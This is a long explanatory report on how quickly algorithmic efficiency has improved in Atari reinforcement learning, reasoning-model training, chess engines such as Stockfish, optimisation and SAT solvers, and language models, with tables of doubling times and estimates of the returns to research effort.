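EfficientZero builds on MuZero and also uses a learned model to search ahead before each action. Van Hasselt and colleagues had suggested that models might be more useful for choosing actions than for generating practice data, which is how SimPLe used them. Ye and colleagues made three changes to MuZero. The first trains the model to predict the next state of the game directly, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at each step instead of little more than a reward. The second trains it to predict the total reward over the next few steps,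 because it is often easier to predict that a player will miss the ball than exactly when. The third uses the model to correct for old experiences that the current agent would no longer produce.

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that reached a similar score without a model of the game. BBF uses a larger network than its predecessors, eight updates per step and strong periodic resets. Most of these components already existed, but enlarging the network alone had made the performance of the earlier SR-SPR agent collapse.

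Since then, scores have barely changed. The table reports the median across games or the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all scores.

| Agent | Date | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | March 2019 | 14% | |
| EfficientZero | November 2021 | 109% | |
| BBF | May 2023 | | above 100% |
| Simulus | February 2025 | | 99% |
| TWISTER | March 2025 | 77% | |
| NASDAQ | June 2026 | | 42% |
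| MeanQ-BBF | November 2026 | | 96% |

Sources disagree about which agent holds the record. *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview from December 2024, names BBF. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) names the agent from *EfficientZero V2* (2024), which extended EfficientZero's approach to simulated robots. Either way, the record was at least 16 months old by July 2025.

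Newer papers often make narrower comparisons. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) claims a record for TWISTER only among agents that learn a model but do not search ahead with it, and TWISTER's median is well below EfficientZero's. *Simulus* (2025) reports about twice the score of DreamerV3, a widely used agent. The new method in *NASDAQ* (2026) scores 42%, not far above the 35% scored by an improved version of Rainbow, an algorithm then almost nine years old.

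Some of these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. DreamerV3 has an interquartile mean of 49% in *Simulus* and 54% in *NASDAQ*. BBF scores above 100% with eight updates per step, but Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) measured only 84% with two in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. Their agent, MeanQ-BBF, which averages the predictions of five BBF networks, reaches 96% with two updates per step, and they expect it to do better with more.

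MeanQ-BBF also uses about 8 times as much computation as BBF for its 12-point gain. A single network of similar size uses 14 times as much and scores 72%, which is worse than BBF. Late in this benchmark's history, researchers are using a lot of computation for small improvements in sample efficiency.

BBF roughly matched EfficientZero's score with the same number of steps, so sample efficiency was roughly unchanged over 18 months. But BBF cut GPU-hours at least 4-fold, which means that training efficiency doubled every 9 months or faster.

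The benchmark's design may also hide progress. Because every agent gets 100,000 steps, a team that reaches the same score in 50,000 has no obvious way to claim a record. Schwarzer and colleagues asked whether the benchmark was still useful after two agents had reached human level overall, and they proposed harder versions. There was still room for improvement on the original, since no agent had reached human level in all 26 games within the limit.

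### Doubling times before and after 2017

Scores after a fixed number of steps can't be converted into a doubling time, but a few papers report how many steps an agent needs to match an older one. The longest series of these comparisons uses DQN's score as the target. Schwarzer and colleagues found that BBF roughly matches DQN on 55 games with 100,000 steps. A less intensive version of BBF, with two updates per step, matched DQN's final score in under 200,000 steps.

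| Level to match | Systems compared | Period | Gain in sample efficiency | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN's best or final score | DQN, Rainbow | February 2015 to October 2017 | 29-fold | 7 months |
| DQN's best or final score | Rainbow, BBF | October 2017 to May 2023 | 9- to 18-fold | 16 to 21 months |
| Rainbow after 20 million steps | Rainbow, BBF | October 2017 to May 2023 | 20-fold | 16 months |
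| Human benchmark in all 57 games | Agent57, MEME | March 2020 to September 2022 | 200-fold | 4 months |

At DQN's level of performance, efficiency took more than twice as long to double after 2017 as it had before. DQN may have reached its best score before the end of its run, which would make Rainbow's gain smaller. But even if DQN peaked halfway through, efficiency would have doubled about every 8 months in the first period, and the conclusion would still hold. The two periods also use slightly different sets of games and averages. BBF's test adds random repetition of the agent's previous action, but Schwarzer and colleagues found that this made little difference.

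Efficiency probably didn't improve at a steady rate in the second period either. In November 2021, EfficientZero came close to DQN's final performance on the 26 games of the two-hour benchmark with 500 times less data. This suggests that efficiency doubled about every 12 months up to 2021 and then did not improve until 2023. The 26 games are easier than the rest, so EfficientZero might not have done as well on the full set.

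There is no record of research effort, so the slowdown could reflect either easy gains running out or researchers moving to other problems. Agent57 and MEME partly support the second explanation. When DeepMind worked on data efficiency for a new goal, it improved it 200-fold on the same games, while progress at DQN's level was slow. The time since somebody first reached a goal seems to predict the speed of progress better than the age of the benchmark does.

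### How few steps could be enough

Sample efficiency has a hard limit, because an agent can't learn from less than one step of experience. For the walker learning from images, Dorner calculated that if the trend continued, the number of steps needed to reach a score of 400 would fall to one within six and a half years. Since nobody expects an agent to learn to walk from one step of experience, the trend has to end well before then.

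The limit makes it harder to test whether gains fade, because progress near it would slow even if researchers kept having equally good ideas, and that slowdown would look just like easy gains running out. The effect should be strongest for low scores, where agents already need few steps. This may also be why efficiency improved faster at high scores than at low ones for all five state-based robots.

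Going from 100,000 steps to one on Atari would take almost 17 more doublings, or about 22 years at 16 months each. The practical limit is probably much closer. Some games give no reward until the player completes a long sequence of actions, and Kapturowski and colleagues doubt that an agent starting from nothing can solve all of them in two hours of play. People learn to play many Atari games acceptably within minutes, as Kielak notes, but they already know about objects, ladders and enemies.

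### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason through problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 47% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics exam. Two months later, *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2025) reported a score of 50% from the same starting model with half as many training steps.

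The apparent doubling of efficiency in two months overstates the gain. DeepSeek had trained its model mainly as a comparison for another technique, so it had little reason to make the training efficient. DAPO also uses more computation per step, because it generates additional answers and discards any problem on which the model's attempts all succeed or all fail. Halving the number of steps therefore saves less than half the computation.

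Khatri, Madaan and colleagues compared recipes more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each run and found that many design choices change how fast a model approaches its ceiling without moving the ceiling much. A few choices change the ceiling itself, and the efficiency gain from those depends on the score at which an analyst compares the recipes. Their recipe, ScaleRL, combines the choices that performed best.

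Other early gains shrank when Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested published models under the same conditions in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They found that reinforcement learning had brought only modest improvements, far smaller than originally claimed. Scores varied with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points, more than DAPO's lead over DeepSeek's model.

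## Decades of chess engines and optimisation solvers

Chess programs (engines) and mathematical solvers have much longer records than any deep learning benchmark. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has rated engines since 1984, and researchers have timed versions of one commercial solver from as early as 1991. If easy improvements run out as a domain ages, progress in both areas should be slow by now. Few of these programs needed any training until recently, so efficiency here means the inverse of the computation a program uses to play at a given level or solve a given problem.

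### Fifty Elo points a year

Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. L. Stephen Coles calculated a lower rate of about 40 a year from 1960 to 1994, and Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured 37.6 a year from 1957 to 2019. The rise was steady. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fits a straight line to the SSDF's top ratings from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump worth ten or more years of ordinary progress. The one notable jump, in 2008, was worth four years.

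In 2008, the SSDF moved some programs to a computer with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average rating on its list by 120 points. At the same time, a new engine, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Hippke (2021), in the discussion of *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, calls the jump an artefact of that list. But Grace found large jumps at about the same time on two other lists, CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware, so at least part of the jump was real.

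In the same data, engines made almost no progress from the 2008 jump to 2013, although Robert Houdart, who wrote the top-rated engine of the time, said that shared open-source code had made strong engines much easier to build. Someone looking at the rating lists in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that chess had run out of easy gains.

Chess engine ratings rose again after the earlier pause. Between 2013 and 2021 the open-source engine Stockfish gained 379 points on the CCRL list, or about 47 a year, according to Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Stockfish was not the leading engine in 2013, so the best rating rose by somewhat less. Some of the earlier pause may also have come from the rating lists themselves. CEGT's top ratings fell by about 200 points in 2012, but the best available play can't have got worse, because people still had access to the older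 engines.

### Separating software from hardware

Long-run chess engine ratings reflect both better programs and faster computers, so a steady trend can hide a change in either. Thompson and colleagues attribute nearly all the improvement to computers. In their data, a tenfold increase in computing power is associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in ratings. The remaining 12% reflects everything else, including better algorithms.

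Because this method regresses on computing power alone, it probably attributes to hardware some gains that came from better programming. Engines and computers improved over the same decades, so a program with more computing power was usually also newer and better.

Running old and new programs on the same machine avoids this problem. VandeWettering (2014) reports in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* that veteran chess programmer Bob Hyatt did this with his engine Crafty and measured a gain of 360 Elo points in the 15 years from 1995. That is 24 points a year, about half the long-run rate. A forum member, fierz, tracked the strongest engine of each year instead of a single program and roughly estimated that software alone added nearly 750 points in 18 years, or 42 a year. Both figures are hard to reconcile with a 12% share.

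Another approach is to slow a modern engine down to the speed of an old computer. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) did this with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016, by limiting how many positions it could examine. At the speed of a good home computer from 1997, it still played at about 3,000 Elo. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2,850 when IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat him that year. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1994. In 2021, after measuring the engine's speed on old processors directly, Hippke revised that date to 1997. Home computers running the software of their own time only reached that level in about 2006, so the better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware.

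The experiment also shows how much the value of extra computation changes with the amount available. The last column gives the average number of Elo points Stockfish 8 lost each time its computation was halved.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Elo lost per halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 24 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 225 |

The individual steps are noisy, partly because the first ones rest on only 100 games each, but the overall pattern is clear. A 24-point improvement is equivalent to a doubling of computation at the top of the range, but only about a tenth of a doubling at the bottom. *The new chess world champion* (2014) describes a similar change over time, with a doubling of speed adding about 50 points in 2004 and closer to 30 ten years later.

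If each doubling of computation adds fewer Elo points as engines get stronger, a steady gain of 50 points a year requires efficiency, hardware or both to double more and more often. A straight line on a chart of Elo against time therefore doesn't mean that efficiency grew at a constant rate.

### Which computer to test on

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that the measured rate of software progress depends on the hardware used for the test. Programmers write engines for the computers of their day, so a new engine may beat an old one partly because it is better on hardware of any speed, and partly because it was designed for bigger computers than the old engine's programmers had.

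He proposed two matches to separate these effects and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment. In the first, the old engine runs on its original hardware, and the tester measures how little computation the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine runs on modern hardware, and the tester measures how much computation the old engine needs to catch up. The first match measures improvement at the task the old engine was built for, although it understates progress if people have stopped developing engines for small machines. The second also includes the benefit of adapting to larger machines.

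Hippke's slowed-down Stockfish resembles the first match. The original estimate was that modern software gives an advantage equivalent to roughly 100 to 1,000 times more computation. If the lower figure is right and the comparison is between engines from about 2006 and Stockfish 8 from 2016, the computation needed to play at Kasparov's level halved about every 18 months.

For the second match, Hippke set Rebel 6, a strong engine of the 1990s, against a current Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which was too one-sided to measure the gap between them, so Hippke compared two versions of Stockfish instead. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Efficiency therefore doubled five times in eight years, or about once every 19 months. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and longer games might give a different result.

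The two tests give similar rates, so they don't suggest that most of the progress came from adapting to bigger computers. However, they cover different years, and the first estimate could be several times too high or too low. Adaptation certainly matters for neural networks. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a late-1990s processor, although engines like it can beat classical ones on modern hardware.

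Estimates of software's share of progress vary widely, and the larger ones mostly come from recent years. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that Tom Adamczewski compared engines in 2022 at a fixed processor clock speed and found that hardware had mattered roughly twice as much as software. In the forum thread *Software vs hardware*, Jouni (2022) quotes a much higher estimate for software from a Stockfish developer known as Vondele, who compared Stockfish 2 on a top 2010 processor with Stockfish 14.1 on a top 2022 processor. The older combination would take about 4,000 times as long to produce analysis of similar quality, and Vondele attributed a factor of 400 to software and 10 to hardware.

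| Method | Period | Software's share |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on computing power | 1957–2019 | up to 12% |
| Engines at a fixed clock speed | history of computer chess | about a third |
| Ratings compared with hardware tests | four decades to 2013 | about half |
| Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 | 2013–2021 | 50% to 70% |
| Stockfish 2 against Stockfish 14.1 | 2010–2022 | 72%, counted in doublings |

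Software's share of the gains would have grown even if software had kept improving at its old pace, because hardware progress slowed. Top processors improved tenfold over 11 or 12 years, or one doubling about every 40 months, which is slow by historical standards.

Hardware also helps to produce the software. In the forum thread *The future of computer chess*, John Kominek (2025) compared five versions of Stockfish and measured larger gains from software than from faster computers. But he adds that Stockfish's developers test their changes on what is effectively a supercomputer cluster, and that the engine would not exist in its current form if they had only phones. In his view, nobody can fully separate the contributions of hardware and software.

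### Stockfish before and after neural evaluation

Until 2020, Stockfish judged positions using formulas that programmers had written and tuned by hand. That year, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network, known as NNUE, designed to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Schröder's *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021* shows the effect on CEGT's ratings for engines running on a single processor, which rose 46 points in 2019, 125 in 2020 and 55 in 2021.

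The evidence for later years is thinner. Thompson and colleagues give the best engine's rating in July 2021 as 3,547. A participant in the forum thread that Corbit (2024) quotes in *Progress over the last 18 years* put Stockfish at about 3,640 in December 2024. If the two ratings are comparable, engines gained about 27 points a year over that period. *The Future of AI*, an online overview, reports that Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, is 46 points stronger than Stockfish 17, but estimates the new version's rating at 3,653, only 13 points above the December 2024 figure.

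The table converts these gains into doubling times for efficiency. The shorter time in each range assumes that doubling computation adds 30 Elo points, and the longer assumes 70, a common rule of thumb among chess programmers.

| Period | Engines | Elo gain a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2010 | Crafty on fixed hardware | 24 | 15 to 35 months |
| 2013–2021 | Stockfish 3 to 13 | 47 | 8 to 18 months |
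| 2018–2019 | Stockfish 9 to 10 | 46 | 8 to 18 months |
| 2019–2020 | Stockfish 10 to 12 | 125 | 3 to 7 months |
| 2020–2021 | Stockfish 12 to 14 | 55 | 7 to 15 months |
| 2021–2024 | Best ratings | 27 | 13 to 31 months |

The direct test of Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13 gave a doubling time of 19 months, so the longer estimates are probably closer to the truth, at least up to 2021. Vondele's 400-fold gain over 11 years is a doubling about every 15 months.

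Programmers had been working on chess for more than 60 years by 2020, when its engines began improving for a year at about the rate published for Go. The next year, the gains returned to roughly their earlier size. This fits the new-method explanation well. Participants in the 2025 forum discussion trace the change to Leela Chess Zero, which had shown that neural networks could evaluate chess positions well. The Stockfish developers then found a way to run one with less computation.

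The ratings compare engines on equal hardware during play, so the gain from neural networks leaves out the computation used to train them. Hand-written formulas needed no such training. Efficiency during play rose sharply in 2020, but the total computation behind the engine also rose.

It is harder to judge whether progress slowed after 2021. Gains fell from around 50 points a year to 27, but a doubling probably adds fewer points now too. If a doubling added 70 points before 2020 and adds 30 now, 27 points a year would mean a doubling every 13 months, which is faster than before.

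### Draws, self-play and the rating ceiling

Chess engine ratings become a poor measure of progress near the top of the scale because most games end in draws. Kominek explains that a chess game is short, so once two engines make only about one mistake per thousand moves, a better engine has few chances to win. The ratings then approach a ceiling however much the programs improve. Kominek's tests suggest a limit near 4,000, and other forum members suggest 4,200 or 4,500. Grace wrote in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* that no particular upper bound was known.

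The ceiling depends on how testers set up the games and calculate the ratings. Lopsided openings produce more decisive results than the balanced openings CCRL uses, and so raise the ceiling. Larry Kaufman (2021), a veteran engine developer, noted that CCRL's rating method shrinks the differences between engines compared with the ordinary Elo formula.

By contrast, matches between versions of the same engine overstate improvement. Stockfish's own tests put version 13 at 631 points above version 3, whereas CCRL, which includes many other engines, put the difference at 379. Two versions share most of their chess knowledge, so a small improvement can decide many games between them without helping as much against other engines.

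These biases could explain why Stockfish 18 appears to be 46 points better by one measure and 13 by another, although the ratings behind the smaller figure may come from different lists. Comparing developers' recent announcements with older public ratings could easily hide a real slowdown, while using public ratings alone could show a slowdown that comes mostly from draws. Measuring how much computation an old version needs to play as well as a new one avoids both problems, provided the test conditions leave room for decisive games. No such test appears to have been published for Stockfish versions after 14.1.

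The benefit of extra computation also differs between engine versions. For Stockfish 1.31, Kominek found that doubling the number of positions examined added at most 100 Elo points. For Stockfish 16, the maximum was about 320, reached only when the engine could examine very few positions. Any single conversion between Elo and computation, such as the 30 or 70 points used above, is therefore an approximation.

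### Estimating the returns to research effort

Stockfish is the best available case for estimating *r*, the returns to research effort, because its developers record both their progress and their work. A contributor proposes a change, called a patch, and the project tests it by playing many fast games before adopting it.

Epoch AI used these records to estimate *r* in the Jones equation. For each update, it converted the measured Elo gain into an equivalent amount of computation, using the project's own data on how much stronger Stockfish gets with more time. If doubling the computation adds 60 points, for example, an update worth 6 points counts as a tenth of a doubling, or about 7% more efficiency. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran. Fitting the equation to the two series gave an *r* of about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The usual 95% range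 would be about 0.54 to 1.12, so the data can't rule out a value above 1.

An *r* of 0.83 means that ideas in chess are getting harder to find. The 32-fold gain between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 would require cumulative effort to grow about 65-fold. Each doubling would require cumulative effort to grow about 2.3-fold, so a project that started from almost nothing and kept its effort constant for ten years would need about 13 more years for its next doubling. Stockfish needed only 15 to 19 months per doubling over a similar period. If the estimate is right, the engine's steady progress came from a large increase in testing rather than a steady supply of easy improvements, and this growing effort would partly explain why the gains do not appear to fade.

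Test counts are an imperfect measure of that effort. They include the computing power used to check ideas but not the time people spend thinking of them, and a simple automated change can take as many games to test as an original idea. They also leave out decades of work on other engines, and counting effort this narrowly makes *r* look smaller than a broader count would.

Self-play inflates Elo gains, but much of the error cancels if the project measures both the patches and the value of extra computation in matches between versions of Stockfish, since both numbers are then inflated. Selection bias is harder to correct. A project adopts patches that do well in tests, and some do well by luck, so adding up the measured gains tends to overstate the total.

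Epoch AI also estimated *r* for image recognition, reinforcement learning, linear programming solvers and SAT solvers. All four medians were above 1, but none differed significantly from 1. For each domain, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate of efficiency to compare with the number of people publishing on the subject. With one data point, the estimate depends partly on the assumptions behind it, and nobody can check how well the equation fits.

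The estimates for the four domains also measure different things: training efficiency for image recognition, sample efficiency for reinforcement learning, and running speed for solvers. The reinforcement learning rate comes from Dorner's learning curves, in which progress did not accelerate to match a rise in publications. Epoch AI gives the Stockfish estimate more weight for these reasons. Bloom and colleagues found returns to research of about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and Epoch AI's attempt to reproduce this gave 0.25. Software research seems to have better returns than research in general, but the evidence is too weak to say whether young areas of software have better returns than old ones.

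In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu attribute 71% of the improvement between AlexNet and a later network, ResNeXt-101, to better algorithms, but only 25% to 30% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to three more recent networks. The share fell because computing power and datasets grew. Their model could not have shown a slowdown in algorithmic progress, because it assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate. They had too few early networks to estimate anything more detailed.

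### Solvers for planning problems

A linear programming solver finds the best values for quantities that must satisfy linear constraints, such as how much of each product a factory should make with limited materials. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send, which makes the problems much harder to solve. Companies pay for faster solvers, so these domains have had steady commercial attention.

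Robert Bixby tested versions of the solver CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 on 1,852 real mixed-integer problems, apparently all on the same hardware. According to Grace, the solver's speed roughly doubled every year. Thorsten Koch and colleagues ran new solvers on old computers and old solvers on new ones to measure progress from 2001 to 2020. They found, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, that algorithms became about 50 times faster for mixed-integer problems and 9 times for linear programming, while computers became about 20 times faster.

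| Problem type | Period | Gain from algorithms | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | 1991–2007 | about 2-fold a year | about 12 months |
| Mixed-integer programming | 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 42 months |
| Linear programming | 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 76 months |

The first two rows are weak evidence that progress in mixed-integer programming became more than three times slower, because their figures for 2001 to 2007, the years both periods cover, don't fit together. If speed doubled every year throughout Bixby's period, those six years alone would produce a 64-fold gain. That is more than Koch and colleagues found for the whole two decades, so solvers would have to have become slower after 2007.

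The figures would agree if most of CPLEX's gains came before 2001. If solvers improved at the later rate from 2001 to 2007, the remaining doublings must have come about every 8 months during the 1990s. The slowdown would then be real, and sharper than the table suggests.

The two figures may instead differ because they come from different sets of problems. Bixby removed many problems that seemed too easy and only a few that seemed too hard. This left many problems that an old solver can barely finish, and a collection like that tends to show large gains, while easy problems leave little to improve. Results also depend on how a tester treats problems that the old solver never finishes. Leaving them out removes the largest improvements, and counting them as finished at the time limit understates those improvements. Without a single set of problems covering the whole period, nobody can say how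 much of the difference between 12 and 42 months is a real slowdown.

The case for a fade is stronger in linear programming. Bixby reported a 3,300-fold gain from algorithms up to 2004, while computers became 1,600 times faster, and then little progress until 2011. The earlier gain amounts to about 1.1 algorithmic doublings for each doubling in hardware speed. Koch and colleagues measured a rate consistent with a slowdown, about 0.7 doublings for each hardware doubling from 2001 to 2020. Computers were also improving more slowly by then, doubling in speed about every 56 months in their comparison, so the slowdown in algorithms looks milder relative to hardware than over time. There is no record of effort for either period, and developers may have moved to mixed-integer problems.

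A new solver can improve quickly at first, even in an old domain. Gurobi's developers released its first version in May 2009, the second in October and the third in April 2010. In the developers' own tests, Gurobi improved faster between the first two versions than between the second and third. They already knew the field's techniques when they started, so the early progress probably came from completing and tuning a new program, which is similar to removing waste from a first training run.

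### SAT solvers and problems that have just become solvable

A SAT solver decides whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false for its variables. Engineers use such solvers to check circuit designs. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Johannes Fichte and colleagues compared two decades of solvers in 2020 and found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to the solvers' improvement.

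Results from the field's regular competitions show no general slowdown. On industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests, Grace calculated that the best solving time fell by 13% a year from 2007 to 2009 and by 36% a year from 2009 to 2011. These rates are equivalent to speed doubling about every 58 months in the first period and every 19 months in the second. The organisers used a newer processor in 2011, but Grace doubts that it explains the whole difference.

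The competition data also allow a more direct test of whether early gains are larger. If solvers improve faster on harder problems than on easy ones, progress on any given problem should slow as solvers get better at it. Grace found this pattern.

| Best time in the earlier contest | Reduction in time per year | Doubling time for speed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 9% | 89 months |
| 1 to 100 seconds | 14% | 55 months |
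| Over 100 seconds | 24% | 31 months |

Part of the pattern may be chance, since a problem that happened to take unusually long in one contest would probably take less time in the next. In one comparison using randomly generated problems, solvers improved most on the hardest types and became slower on the easiest, but another found no relationship between difficulty and improvement.

Individual problems show the same thing over a longer period. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, compared solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine problems, with a time limit of 1,800 seconds. These are the results, in seconds, for five of the problems.

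| Problem | 1994 solver | 1996 solver | First 2003 solver | Second 2003 solver | 2008 solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over limit | 35 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| 4pipe_4_ooo | over limit | over limit | 17 | 111 | 45 |
| fifo8_300 | over limit | over limit | 349 | 54 | 39 |
| c6288 | over limit | over limit | over limit | over limit | over limit |

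The first problem became about 15,000 times faster to solve in two years and then barely changed. The second took longer to become solvable, improved about 100-fold between 1996 and 2003, and then also levelled off. Meanwhile, new solvers were solving problems that none of their predecessors could finish. Judged by the first problem alone, progress would seem to fade sharply after 1996, even though the domain as a whole was still improving.

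Marques-Silva chose the problems to illustrate fast progress, and it is unclear what hardware the solvers ran on. Further gains are also hard to measure once a solver takes only a few hundredths of a second. Still, the pattern matches the Atari results, where efficiency rose fastest soon after an agent first reached a goal. Erdil and Besiroglu find a similar pattern in image recognition. In their model, the computation needed for 60% accuracy on ImageNet halves about every 8 months, while the computation needed for 88%, which was close to the best results at the time, halves in less than one month.

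A newly solved problem in an old domain can behave much like a newly targeted domain. The first successful method may barely work, and later solvers then eliminate most of the computation it needed.

Chess and mixed-integer programming may also be unusually favourable examples of old domains, since people tend to keep long records where there is progress to report. In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed algorithms more widely, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They grouped the known methods for each problem into a family. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, around half of these families had improved little or not at all. The others typically improved as fast as hardware or faster, at least on problems of moderate size. Some of the families without progress may have reached a mathematical limit early, and others may have attracted little interest.

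## Language models: statistical fits and retraining experiments

Language modelling is about as old as commercial solvers, but companies have put far more money into it in recent years. Its record helps show whether heavy investment can keep an old domain improving.

### From n-grams to neural translation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. For decades, most models estimated these probabilities by counting. A trigram model, for example, uses how often each word followed the previous two words in its training text. Researchers score language models by perplexity. A perplexity of 100 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 100 equally likely words.

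Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, combined most of the promising techniques introduced since 1987. Some gave better estimates for word sequences missing from the training text, while others grouped similar words or raised the probability of recent words. Together they cut perplexity by 50% compared with a standard trigram model when the training text had 100,000 words, but by only 41% when it had 284 million. Goodman also tested counting sequences of up to 20 words, but longer sequences stopped helping at five to seven words.

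In a partly joking section titled "All hope abandon, ye who enter here", Goodman argues that commercial speech recognisers still used trigrams because no improvement justified its extra storage and computing time. The best combination of improvements reduced recognition errors by only 8.9%. After 14 years of research, the models predicted text better but took more computing to run, so efficiency improved little.

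Goodman also tested an early neural network by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It reached a perplexity of 258, compared with 254.6 for Goodman's best counting model with similar inputs, and Goodman judged the neural approach very promising. Neural networks took another decade or more to displace n-grams, as these counting models are called, and gains from n-grams had run short long before then.

Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold efficiency gain in neural translation over the three years from Seq2Seq to the Transformer, and a 9-fold gain from GNMT to the Transformer in the last of those years. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests a gain of about 7-fold over the first two years, or a doubling about every 9 months, compared with about every 4 months in the third. This estimate is rough because GNMT was a better translator than Seq2Seq, so the two comparisons use different target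 scores. Still, progress seems to have sped up when the Transformer arrived, with no sign of an early burst that faded.

### Fitting a scaling law to published models

Nobody has retrained hundreds of old language models to measure their efficiency. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a single formula to them:

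$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here *L* is the model's loss (the logarithm of its perplexity), *N* is its number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text and *Y* is the year of publication. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. Without the two exponential terms, the formula is an ordinary scaling law, in which loss falls as models and datasets grow. The exponential terms allow loss to fall each year even when model size and the amount of training text stay the same.

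The fitted rates *a* and *b* show how quickly the required parameters and data fall. If the parameters needed for a given loss halve every *T*<sub>N</sub> months and the data every *T*<sub>D</sub> months, the computation, which is proportional to their product, halves every *T* months, where

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

Ho and colleagues found that the required computation halved about every 8 months. The first version of their paper gave an interval of 5 to 14 months. The conference version, which pools several variants of the formula, gave roughly 2 to 22 months.

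Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier used the same approach for image recognition and estimated a doubling time of 9 months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months. The language and vision estimates are nearly identical and their intervals overlap almost completely, so they can't show which field's efficiency improved faster. The 16-month doubling time that Hernandez and Brown measured by retraining image networks also falls within both intervals.

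Like Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the formula assumes a constant rate of progress, so it can't reveal a gradual slowdown. Ho and colleagues tested for a single change in the rate by letting it differ before and after the start of a given year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. The estimated rate was higher after the cutoff each time, but the difference was large only for 2017. The test gives no sign that progress faded, but they describe it as "statistically under-powered", so it could easily have missed a moderate slowdown.

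Another result from Ho and colleagues looks more like a fade. They attribute 44% of the improvement between a 2012 model and one from 2016 to better use of data, but only 13% between a 2018 Transformer and DeepMind's Gopher from 2021. They find rapid growth in spending on computing a more convincing explanation than a decline in innovation, since it can shrink the share even if algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

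Newer models in the data are usually also larger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computation. The formula also treats all laboratories as equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that differences between laboratories could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to 9 times slower.

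### Retraining old and new designs

Experiments can separate the effects of methods and computation more directly. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models with and without innovations from the past decade and measured how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. They started from the LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer.

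Most changes to the Transformer since 2017 saved little computation. Better normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, and better optimisers each reduced the required computation less than 2-fold. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from replacing the LSTM, gives 21.7-fold, but the combined changes produced only a 7.9-fold saving.

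The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer was different because its benefit grew with scale. To reach an easy target, the Transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the LSTM, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold saving at the computing budgets of 2017.

They identify one other change whose benefit grew with scale. In 2020, a team at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in computation on larger models. Two years later, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. The correction made little difference to small models but helped large ones much more.

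| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 computing budgets |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

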